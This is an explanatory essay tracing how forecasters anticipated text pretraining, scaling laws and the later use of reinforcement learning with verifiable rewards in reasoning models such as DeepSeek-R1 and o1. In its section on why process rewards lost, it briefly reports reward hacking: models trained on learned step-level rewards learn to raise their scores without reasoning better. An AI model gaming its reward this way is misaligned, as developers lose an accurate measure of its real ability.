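The broad forecast has done well, since developers reached today's models mainly by scaling up familiar kinds of learning systems. Christiano's narrower guess in the same essay did worse at first. He thought developers would most likely use RL to train superhuman prosaic AGI, because other methods would need new ideas to get past the human level. Over the next several years, most of the gains came from pretraining, although developers later brought RL back as a further stage.

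### The argument from compression

A small group had long claimed that predicting text was enough for AI. Mahoney's *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999) proposed measuring AI by how far a program can shrink a standard body of text. By August 2006, Mahoney had turned the proposal into a public benchmark, described in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*. The benchmark became linked to the Hutter Prize, a cash award funded by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter.

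Compression depends on prediction because a good compressor gives short codes to likely text. If a string s has probability P(s), its ideal code has length

log₂ (1 / P(s)) bits

A string with probability 1/8 gets 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 gets 10. A program that assigns a higher probability to "recognize speech" than to "reckon eyes peach" can therefore store ordinary English in less space.

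The step from compression to intelligence uses the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Let q be a question and qa the same question followed by an answer a. A machine that knows the probability of every string can calculate how likely a person is to give that answer:

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

If a string has probability 0.001 of beginning with q and 0.0004 of beginning with qa, a person would answer q with a 40 per cent of the time. A machine that picked its answers with these probabilities would be indistinguishable from the person, assuming that the judge and the human contestant share them. Mahoney argued that relaxing this assumption only makes the test easier for the machine.

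Besides anticipating the training objective, Mahoney's argument implied that one model could do many tasks, since he held that a sufficiently good model of text would also solve translation and speech recognition. Modern language models likewise answer a typed question with a likely continuation.

However, the argument is about a perfect model, and Mahoney offered no evidence that an imperfect one would be useful or affordable. The best compressors of the time modelled text only at the level of words. Mahoney considered it an open question whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone, although fifty years of failed attempts to write the knowledge in by hand suggested that learning was more likely to work.

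The contest rules also discouraged the design that came to dominate. Mahoney chose one gigabyte of Wikipedia and argued against using more, partly because a program with much more text could estimate a sentence's probability by counting how often it occurred, without learning any grammar or meaning. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", the 2020 paper that measured how language models improve with size, used 96 gigabytes.

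Contestants also had to count the size of the decompressing program, including anything it had already learned. According to the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, this made large neural networks uncompetitive, because their learned values might take up more space than the text itself. A program could avoid this problem by starting untrained and learning as it went through the file, so that only its short source code counted. Very large transformers have set records on the text this way, but they are too slow for the contest.

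A careful reader in 2006 could have concluded that text prediction was a broad enough objective. But the argument gave no reason to favour neural networks, or to expect success within fifteen years rather than fifty.

### LeCun's cake

The next sign was an argument about the supply of training data. At a leading machine learning conference in December 2016, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019). Most of the cake was unsupervised learning, which uses data without human labels. Supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, was the icing, and RL was the cherry on top.

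LeCun based the comparison on rough estimates in the slides. An RL system predicts an occasional reward and gets a few bits of information for some of its samples. A supervised system predicts a category or a few numbers and gets 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. A system that predicts missing parts of its own input, such as the next frames of a video, gets millions of bits per sample. LeCun warned that these bits are unreliable, but a large network needs a lot of information to set its many values.

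The slides supported this with a calculation by Geoffrey Hinton. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so setting all the connections would take something like 10⁵ pieces of information per second, which only perception can supply.

LeCun's argument identified the training paradigm but did not single out text as the data. His slides mention filling in missing words as one example among many, but the prediction systems they present work on images and video. They also describe generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and a second tries to tell them from real data, as "extremely promising". Judged only by the number of bits, video looked like a better source of training data than text. LeCun's 2016 talk abstract, *Deep Unsupervised Learning*, made the same general case for training very large systems on unannotated "natural" data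 to give them common sense.

RL researchers responded with a serious argument that the shortage of bits would matter less if engineers could multiply rewards. DeepMind researchers drew a cake covered in cherries, and in 2017 Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, illustrated the point with a technique called hindsight experience replay. When an agent fails to reach its goal, the technique treats whatever the agent did reach as the goal, so the agent can learn from every attempt.

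Synced reports that by early 2019 LeCun preferred the term self-supervised learning, in which the data supply their own labels, and predicted that the future lay in very large networks trained this way on massive amounts of data. The first GPT model and Google's BERT already existed by then, so this was an easier forecast than the one from 2016. Someone who accepted the argument about bits in 2016 could reasonably have expected prediction to take up most of training, but would still have had to guess what the model would predict.

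### Experiments with text, 2015 to 2017

The experimental evidence began in November 2015 with *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, in which Dai and Le trained LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, a type of recurrent network, on unlabelled text and then on labelled tasks such as deciding whether a film review was positive. They pretrained one network to predict the next word and another, called a sequence autoencoder, to read a passage into a single list of numbers and then try to reproduce the passage from it.

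| Errors on the test set | No pretraining | Next-word prediction | Sequence autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 13.5% | 7.64% | 7.24% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 20.3% | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups (sorting emails by topic) | 18.0% | 15.3% | 15.6% |

Autoencoding and next-word prediction both helped on the longer documents, and neither was clearly better. On IMDB the autoencoder did better than next-word prediction, whose error rate is 7.64 per cent in the paper's table and 8.98 per cent in its text. Dai and Le suggested that predicting the next few words was too short-term an objective. Someone relying on these results might well have chosen the autoencoder, which the field later abandoned.

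The effect of adding text was a more useful clue. On Rotten Tomatoes, the autoencoder's error fell from 20.3 to 18.6 per cent when Dai and Le pretrained it on unlabelled IMDB reviews, and to 16.7 per cent with 7.9 million film reviews from Amazon. They pointed out that unlabelled data are much cheaper than labels. By the end of 2015, an observer could infer that unlabelled text could partly replace labels, and that more of it helped.

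Few researchers acted on this. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) found that language-model pretraining was very effective on every dataset it covered. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) found that pretraining significantly improved systems that turn one text into another. But the second paper, in a version that cites work from 2017, reported that studies showing such benefits were rare and that unsupervised learning was not widely used for this purpose.

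For *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (April 2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a recurrent network only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. Training took about a month on four graphics processors. They found a single unit whose value tracked whether a review was favourable. Classifying IMDB reviews by that unit alone was 92.3 per cent accurate, and using all 4,096 units raised accuracy only to 92.9 per cent. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote mostly positive or negative reviews.

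OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reported that a network trained to predict the next step in its input had learned a fairly abstract concept, sentiment, without being given labels for it. With as few as 11 labelled examples, the network matched an earlier system that had used 6,920. The researchers were "very surprised" and thought the effect was a general property of certain large networks trained this way. OpenAI concluded that training such networks on large amounts of data "may be a good approach".

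The same experiment also gave reasons for doubt. On Yelp business reviews, accuracy rose by only a little over 1 per cent as the number of labelled examples grew 10,000-fold, and it ended just below the accuracy of a simple method based on counting phrases. Radford and colleagues called this a "capacity ceiling" and suggested a better architecture, a larger model and more varied text.

This result also bears on the argument from compression. The network needed 1.12 bits per character of review, and Mahoney had estimated the information content of plain English at about 1 bit per character, plus a quarter of a bit for punctuation and capitals. The comparison is loose because the texts differ, but the network had apparently come close to Mahoney's figure while nowhere near passing the Turing test. The small remaining difference in prediction must therefore have corresponded to a large difference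 in ability.

### GPT and BERT

The transformer appeared two months after OpenAI published the sentiment neuron, and a year later OpenAI combined the two. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained the first GPT, a 12-layer transformer, to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. In its announcement of 11 June, *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018), OpenAI called it a combination of two existing ideas.

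Radford and colleagues chose the transformer because it kept track of longer stretches of text than an LSTM. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model separately for each task by continuing its training on labelled examples. It set records on 9 of 12 tasks, beating systems that other researchers had designed for each one. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, it improved on the previous best score by 8.9 percentage points.

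By mid-2018 there was good evidence for pretraining on text and for using a transformer to do it. But Radford and colleagues wrote that the best training objective was still unclear, because language modelling, translation and judging the coherence of a text had each beaten the others on some tasks. In October 2018 Google released BERT, a transformer that learned to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. It quickly became a standard starting point for research on understanding text, though it is poorly suited to writing text from left to right. At the end of 2018, recent results would have supported a forecast that BERT's objective would prevail.

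The third development had not yet happened, because both models still needed fine-tuning for each task. In February 2019 OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, described existing systems as "narrow experts" and proposed that a language model could learn tasks from examples that occur naturally in text, such as a web page that gives a French sentence and its English translation. OpenAI tested GPT-2 on several tasks without fine-tuning, but on many of them it did much worse than specialised systems.

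### The evidence of 2020

In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, reported how fast language models improve with size. The researchers trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters (the values a network learns) and as many as 1.5 billion. They recorded each model's loss, the average of log(1/P) over the tokens that actually came next. Apart from units, this is Mahoney's code length per token.

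The loss followed simple power laws. When neither data nor training time was the limit, a model with N parameters had a loss of about

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant fitted to the data. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. A similar law with an exponent of 0.050 related loss to the computing power used in training, if developers divided it well between size and data. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050 ≈ 0.89. These are small gains for large expenditures, but the trends were smooth over more than six orders of magnitude.

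Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of a transformer had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Forecasters could therefore predict performance almost entirely from the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power, with little architectural detail.

OpenAI tested the trend in May 2020 with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The formula for N implies a loss about 30 per cent lower than that of a model with 1.5 billion, provided that data are not the limit. The observed relation between loss and computing power held for roughly another two orders of magnitude, with only small deviations. GPT-3 could also often perform a task after seeing a few worked examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. Given such examples, it correctly answered 71.2 per cent of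 the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, which was more than any fine-tuned model that also had to answer from memory. It still failed at some apparently simple tasks. For example, it did no better than guessing when judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

Evidence for all three developments was now strong. A company could estimate in advance the loss it would reach with a given budget, which made a very large training run easier to justify. The laws did not predict which abilities would appear at which loss, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trends had to flatten eventually. Their recommendation to use most of any extra computing power for larger models turned out to be wrong. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. The general forecast that larger models with more data would keep improving still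 held.

### What language researchers believed in 2022

Two years after GPT-3, most specialists in natural language processing (NLP) still doubted that scale would be enough. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed the field in May and June 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). They analysed answers from 327 people, about 5 per cent of those who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. Americans were over-represented, making up 58 per cent of respondents but 35 per cent of the field's main association. Almost three-quarters of respondents worked in universities, and 37 per cent had heard of the survey through Twitter.

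One statement in the survey was that scaled-up versions of established techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be sufficient to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Only 17 per cent of those who took a side agreed, but respondents predicted, on average, that 47 per cent of their colleagues would. This was the survey's largest gap between predicted and actual agreement. If anything, it is slightly understated, because respondents chose among ranges of 20 percentage points, which the researchers scored at their midpoints. A respondent who correctly chose the lowest range counted as having predicted 10 per cent, which is below the actual 17.

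A researcher could foresee the success of language models and still reject the statement, which covers practically every important problem, because of one stubborn exception. The 17 per cent is therefore not the share who foresaw that success. Indeed, 57 per cent agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI, and 82 per cent expected companies to produce the most-cited research of the next ten years.

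In other answers, half of the specialists thought that explicit representations of language structure, based on linguistic theory, would be necessary for some important problems, and 51 per cent said the same of strong assumptions built in by experts. About 61 per cent thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. Michael and colleagues found this surprising, because even the most-cited systems of 2022 did not seem to meet that description. The leading models since then have continued to learn language structure from text. Some important problem might still require representations based on linguistic theory, but the trend has gone against that expectation.

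The gap between researchers' actual views and their predictions of their colleagues' views also matters to anyone who forecasts by following a field's public discussion. In 2022 such a person would have thought that the case for scale had persuaded about half of NLP researchers, nearly three times the true share. That impression was closer to how things turned out than the researchers' own opinions were, but by luck, since the respondents were predicting their colleagues' opinions and not the technology.

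### Telling the right forecasters from the wrong ones

The first development was partly foreseen. Mahoney argued for text prediction in 1999, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake with unsupervised learning as its base in 2016, and OpenAI's researchers said in 2017 that next-step prediction might be a good approach. The transformer was closer to unforeseen, since it had no public track record before 2017. The third development falls between these two, because the argument from compression implied it but almost nobody had shown it working.

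These successes are easy to overrate, because people look for early believers only after they know what happened. In 2016, RL, brain emulation, symbolic rules and systems that learn causal models all had serious advocates. Whichever approach had won, a historian could have found someone who had recommended it years earlier.

Reputation did not separate the right forecasters from the wrong ones either. In August 2019, AI Impacts published a list of arguments that current methods would not lead to human-level AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued that deep learning needed too much data and transferred poorly between tasks. Judea Pearl, who co-developed the theory of transport, argued that learning systems lacked causal models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed to tasks, such as skilled handling of objects, that decades of work had not solved. Several of these critics identified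 real weaknesses. The argument about data depended on people being unable to generate or collect enough of it, but the web turned out to contain a great deal of text. GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples weakened the argument about transfer within a year.

Even the early believers were wrong about important details. Mahoney wanted a small collection of text, and LeCun looked mainly to images and video. Dai and Le got better results with an autoencoder than with a language model on the task they studied most closely. Nobody in 2016 had described GPT-3 in the detail a developer would need.

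Impressive demonstrations were also a poor guide, since in 2016 RL had the better ones. Pretraining's advantage was the source of its training signal. A game supplies unlimited practice and an exact score, but most real tasks supply neither, and labels cost money. Text already existed in enormous quantities, and every word could be used as a prediction target. LeCun, in his count of bits, and Dai and Le, in their remark about cheap data, had made this point publicly by the end of 2016. It was a reason to prefer training on unlabelled data before the winning system existed, though it was not enough to choose between text and video or between next-word prediction and its competitors.

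A second clue was that the error rate of Dai and Le's model fell as they added text, which suggested that adding more would bring further progress. This evidence was thin because it came from one small dataset, and the plateau in OpenAI's 2017 experiment suggested otherwise. No measurements covered a wide enough range to support a confident extrapolation until 2020. A reasonable forecaster at the end of 2016 might therefore have given pretraining on unlabelled data a substantial probability, and next-token prediction on text a much smaller one.

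In 2016, OpenAI was training both game-playing agents and language models, so it did not have to choose between them. The sentiment neuron model took a month to train on four processors, and the company could spend more as results improved. A forecaster predicting designs several years ahead has to assign probabilities before those experiments are run.

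## Reinforcement learning for reasoning, 2022 to 2025

In 2016 reinforcement learning (RL) had the most impressive demonstrations in AI, but by 2020 pretraining on text had overtaken it. RL came back in 2024 as a later stage in training language models, and it produced models that reason at length before they answer. Many people had expected RL to improve language models in roughly this way, but most of those who described the method in detail expected something more elaborate than what worked.

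### Rewarding the right answer

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the developer starts with a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with numerical answers or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem. The program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. The cycle repeats thousands of times with new problems.

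The procedure also needs a rule for how strongly each attempt should count. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a simple one in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), under the name group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It compares an attempt only with the model's other attempts at the same problem:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A_i is the resulting score. Suppose a model tries four times to multiply 17 by 24 and gets the correct answer, 408, once.

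| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 | 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 308 | 0 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √0.1875 ≈ 0.433, so the correct attempt scores 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If three of the four attempts were correct, each of those would score 0.58 and the single failure would score −1.73. The rule gives the most weight to whichever result is unusual for the model. When all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

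GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same score, so a correct solution that contains a blunder reinforces the blunder too. Over many attempts this should mostly average out, because blunders tend to lead to wrong answers. PPO, the older standard method, is meant to score tokens more precisely. It trains a value model, a second network that predicts from an unfinished attempt how well it will turn out. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained. GRPO doesn't use one, so it keeps two sets of weights in memory instead of three, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

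The clearest public test of the method came from DeepSeek in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL directly from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it any worked solutions. At each of 10,400 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed a format that separated the reasoning from the answer.

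The researchers tracked R1-Zero's progress on the AIME, an American contest for strong secondary-school mathematicians in which every answer is a whole number. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and to 86.7 per cent when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Its responses also grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. Attempts in which the model checked its work or tried another approach presumably succeeded more often, so training made them more common. At one point in training, the model suddenly began to use "wait" much more often when it reviewed its reasoning.

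Extra computation alone does not explain the gain. When Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, its accuracy rose only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent. The pretraining data are a more serious concern, because the researchers acknowledge that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They therefore repeated the experiment on a small mathematics model that predated OpenAI's first reasoning model. It reached 22.3 per cent, against 7.9 per cent for the conventionally trained version. This gain was much smaller, but the model cannot have got it by copying a reasoning model.

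The method works only if the model sometimes solves the problem. If it succeeds in 15.6 per cent of attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.844¹⁶ ≈ 0.93. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the probability is about 0.0016, and almost every group is useless for training. DeepSeek's early experiments on general models with 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful gains on the AIME. Substantial gains appeared only with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

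### What people expected in 2022 and 2023

Models first showed signs of reasoning in this way without any extra training. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large language models solve more problems if the prompt includes a few examples with the steps written out, a technique they called chain-of-thought prompting. It raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 18 to 57 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Pretraining had evidently given the model abilities that it could not fully use when it answered immediately.

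In March 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published a method called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). A model wrote out its reasoning for each problem, and the researchers trained it on the reasoning that had led to correct answers, then repeated the process. When the model failed, they gave it the answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led there. They noted that the procedure approximates a standard form of RL. Apart from the hints, it is close to the method DeepSeek used three years later, but few people would have guessed that from STaR's results. Its model had 6 billion parameters and solved about 11 per cent of GSM8K.

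Forecasters at the time mostly predicted scores. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best result by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected 12.7 per cent, but Google's Minerva reached 50.3 per cent. In early 2022 Paul Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, gave at least 16 per cent. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Progress was faster than nearly all of these forecasts implied. But even a forecaster who predicted the scores correctly would have known little about the method, because Minerva's gains came from pretraining on mathematical text and sampling many answers, without RL.

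Researchers disagreed over what to reward. A developer can reward the final answer, or use a process reward model, a second network that scores each step of the reasoning. In November 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches on GSM8K. Both gave similar error rates on final answers, and rewarding answers alone took less human labelling. Feedback on the steps was better at removing faulty reasoning from solutions with correct final answers.

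OpenAI's "Let's Verify Step by Step", from May 2023, seemed to establish that reward models work better when trained to judge each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. Hunter Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and trained a process reward model on them. They then had a language model write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and used the reward model to pick one. It picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of a sample of MATH problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model trained to judge only final answers. The researchers did not use the reward model to train the language model, which they left as a natural next step.

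The other popular idea was tree search, in which a program explores many possible continuations and judges where each would lead. AlphaGo had won at Go this way. In June 2023 Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, told Wired that the lab's upcoming Gemini model would combine some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the abilities of large language models.

Both ideas shaped the reaction to Q*. On 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that some staff had warned the board about a discovery. The report connected the warning with a project called Q*, which could solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. It gave almost no technical details, so people guessed from the name how Q* worked. In RL, Q usually stands for the reward an agent can expect after an action, and A* is a well-known search algorithm.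 Within two days, the researcher Nathan Lambert published a detailed hypothesis that combined a tree of reasoning steps with a process reward model. LeCun thought Q* was probably OpenAI's attempt at planning.

Q* later became Strawberry, which became o1, according to the notes to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), a podcast interview with the OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek. Anyone who concluded in November 2023 that OpenAI had found a promising way to train models to reason was therefore right, though the published guesses about how it worked were much less reliable.

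### From Aschenbrenner's forecast to DeepSeek-R1

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI until that spring, made the best-known forecast in June 2024. His essay series *Situational Awareness* argued that fairly simple changes, which he called "unhobbling", would release abilities that models had but could not yet use. He wrote that models of the time could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, like a person given a few minutes for a hard problem. Using millions might improve them as much as a very large increase in training would. He thought a small amount of RL might be enough to teach a model to correct its errors, make plans and search over possible solutions.

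This was a good forecast, made three months before o1. Aschenbrenner identified the bottleneck and the kind of training that would relieve it, but he did not specify the reward, and his passage about searching is compatible with several designs. He wrote that he relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. An outsider with the same public record would probably have been less confident.

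Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and, like Aschenbrenner, a former employee, also came close. In August 2024 he argued that RL could be a breakthrough for language models if the reward was truly objective, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*. The usual practice then was to train on human preferences, which he compared to a "vibe check". His condition describes verifiable rewards well.

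OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024. It solved 74 per cent of that year's AIME problems on the first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that results improved steadily with more RL and with more computation when answering, but it kept the training method secret and hid the chain of thought from users, so outsiders continued to guess how it worked. In a talk that autumn, Sasha Rush of Cornell University sorted the hypotheses into four groups: guessing and checking, process rewards, tree search in the style of AlphaZero, and training on examples of self-correction. As far as outsiders can tell, the simplest hypothesis, guessing and checking, was correct.

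Meanwhile many observers thought progress was slowing. In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that the newest large models were improving less than their developers had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Gary Marcus took the reports as confirmation that language models had reached diminishing returns. Altman replied that "there is no wall". On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, which scored 96.7 per cent on the AIME.

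The reports may well have been accurate about pretraining. The mistake was to treat a slowdown in pretraining as a slowdown in overall progress, two months after OpenAI had published a chart showing gains from another source. Web Directions' *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* summarises an interview with Ashvin Nair, a former member of the reasoning team, who recalled that progress looked smooth inside OpenAI while outsiders saw leaps. Outside forecasters could see only the models that OpenAI released.

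DeepSeek published R1's weights and an account of its training on 20 January 2025. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, then wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's recipe was similar, but Chen wrote only "some", so the two recipes may still have differed in important ways.

### Why the elaborate methods lost

Guo and colleagues tried both favoured methods, process rewards and tree search, and list them under "Unsuccessful Attempts". With process rewards, they found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was right, since models gave unreliable labels and people could not label enough steps. And when a learned model assigns the rewards, the model being trained learns to get higher rewards without reasoning better.

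That last problem explains why "Let's Verify Step by Step" misled people. Its 2023 evidence was sound, but it concerned using a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, to choose among finished solutions. A process reward model that makes some errors can still choose well among solutions from a model that wasn't trained on its scores. If those scores become the reward, training pushes the model towards wrong steps that score well. Guo and colleagues themselves report that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers.

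An earlier experiment might have misled DeepSeek. In its tests for *DeepSeekMath* in early 2024, rewarding individual steps did slightly better than rewarding only the outcome. The experiment was small, and models exploit a learned reward more as training continues, which may be why the advantage did not last.

Tree search had a different problem, which was the number of possible sequences. Five moves in chess, with typically around 35 legal options each, allow about 50 million sequences, while five tokens from a language model's vocabulary of roughly 100,000 allow about 10²⁵. DeepSeek's researchers limited how far the search could extend from each point, but it then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also needed a value model to judge unfinished reasoning, as AlphaGo had judged board positions, and could not train one well enough for repeated rounds of search to keep improving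 the language model.

People had reason to expect search. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad with a method modelled on AlphaZero. But AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step, so it avoided the trouble DeepSeek had with ordinary prose. In early January 2025, less than two weeks before DeepSeek's paper appeared, Microsoft researchers reported that rStar-Math, which combined tree search with a step-level reward model, had brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 53 per cent on the AIME.

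Guo and colleagues caution that their failed attempts don't show that these approaches cannot work, and later research supports that caution. *DeepSearch* (2025) puts tree search back into RL training. It divides a solution into pieces of 256 tokens and searches over sequences of up to about 64 pieces. Longer pieces made the tree narrower and correct solutions harder to find. In November 2025 DeepSeek trained a model to grade the reasoning in whole mathematical proofs and used its grades as rewards, because a proof has no final number to check. Simple outcome rewards prevailed in 2025 for problems with checkable answers, but a forecast about other kinds of problems would need separate evidence.

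Outcome rewards were also cheaper. A program that compares two numbers costs almost nothing to run and doesn't need retraining when the model finds an exploit, whereas OpenAI had paid people for 800,000 judgements. In 2023, especially after Uesato's result, a forecaster might have picked outcome rewards as the method a company could run millions of times with the least human labour. That argument would not have been conclusive, because a one-bit reward for thousands of tokens looks extremely inefficient, as LeCun's cake analogy had implied.

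The choice of rewards affects whether people can read a model's reasoning. Step-level rewards would have graded the chain of thought directly, whereas R1-Zero's reward for correctness ignored it. R1-Zero's reasoning was not always readable and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore first trained the finished R1 on several thousand examples of readable reasoning, then added a reward for keeping to one language, although this reward slightly lowered performance. R1's helpfulness reward covered only the final summary, but its harmlessness reward also covered the reasoning. A safety researcher who had correctly predicted "RL with outcome rewards" in 2022 would still not have known that DeepSeek would base rewards partly on the contents of the chain of thought.

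Smaller models often learn to reason by imitating a larger model's outputs rather than through RL. Guo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 800,000 examples generated with R1, and it scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME, compared with 47.0 per cent for a model of the same size trained with large-scale RL. Many systems that reason like R1 have therefore not undergone large-scale RL themselves, and a forecaster who assigns probabilities to training paradigms has to count them separately from those that have.

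### An old favourite in a new position

Forecasters had expected developers to use RL. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, describes Google as "all-in on RL" before its researchers introduced the transformer. Christiano guessed in 2016 that developers would use RL to get past the human level. Most people got the order wrong. The agents that played Go and Dota 2 learned largely through play, so it was natural to expect that a general agent would learn about the world in the same way, perhaps picking up language as it went. Developers instead pretrained a model on text and applied RL at the end.

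Pretraining has to come before RL because RL can learn only if some attempts succeed. An untrained network that produces random tokens will practically never write a correct proof, so every group of attempts scores zero. A pretrained model succeeds often enough to learn. RL on language problems therefore could not have worked with the models of 2016, however much computing power a laboratory used.

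At least one person apparently foresaw that generative pretraining would come first and RL second. In 许's *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, a Chinese translation of an interview, Tworek recalls an OpenAI staff meeting in early 2019 where Sutskever said the company needed to train a huge generative model on all the data it could get, then train that model with RL. This describes the recipe for o1 in useful detail, five years early and before GPT-3 existed. The account deserves some discount because Tworek was recalling the meeting after the plan had succeeded, and people are less likely to bring up plans that failed in interviews.

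The same interview shows that Sutskever's plan was little help in predicting timing. When GPT-3 began training, Tworek immediately wondered how to apply RL to it, and the first version of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, came out of such experiments. For a long time the attempts produced no large gains. Then a model showed faint signs that the approach might work, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the team the processors to scale it up. Someone who believed in the plan in 2019 would have seen several years of disappointing evidence before it worked, and could reasonably have given up.

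### Reinforcement learning since R1

Aschenbrenner's "small amount of RL" was about right at first. By DeepSeek's figures, training R1-Zero took roughly 101,000 processor-hours, compared with 2.66 million for pretraining its base model, so RL added less than 4 per cent. The share then rose quickly. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had increased the computing power for RL about tenfold between o1 and o3. In July, an xAI chart for Grok 4 showed RL using about as much computing power as pretraining. DeepSeek reported in December that its post-training used more than 10 per cent as much computing power as pretraining. These figures differ so much that an industry average would mean little, and leading developers seldom publish the split for their current models.

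Such growth raises the total training budget relatively little only while RL's share of it is small. If RL takes 4 per cent of the budget, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by 36 per cent. If it takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI made this argument in May 2025 and concluded that RL's rapid scaling might slow within about a year, though it could still keep growing with the overall budget.

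The basic recipe was still in use in 2026. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes it with the same group-relative scores and rewards of 1 and 0. *Transformer* credits RLVR with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but notes that most of what models know still comes from pretraining.

Researchers have disagreed about how much RL adds to the abilities a model gets from pretraining. In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared RL-trained models with the pretrained models they came from. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the pretrained models solved more of the problems when given hundreds of attempts. This suggested that RL had mainly made existing abilities more reliable. A month later researchers at Nvidia reported that longer RL training produced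 solutions that the original model never found in any number of attempts. The two results are compatible if short runs make existing abilities more reliable and long runs add new ones. Models have since proved new theorems, which makes it hard to believe that RL can add only a little.

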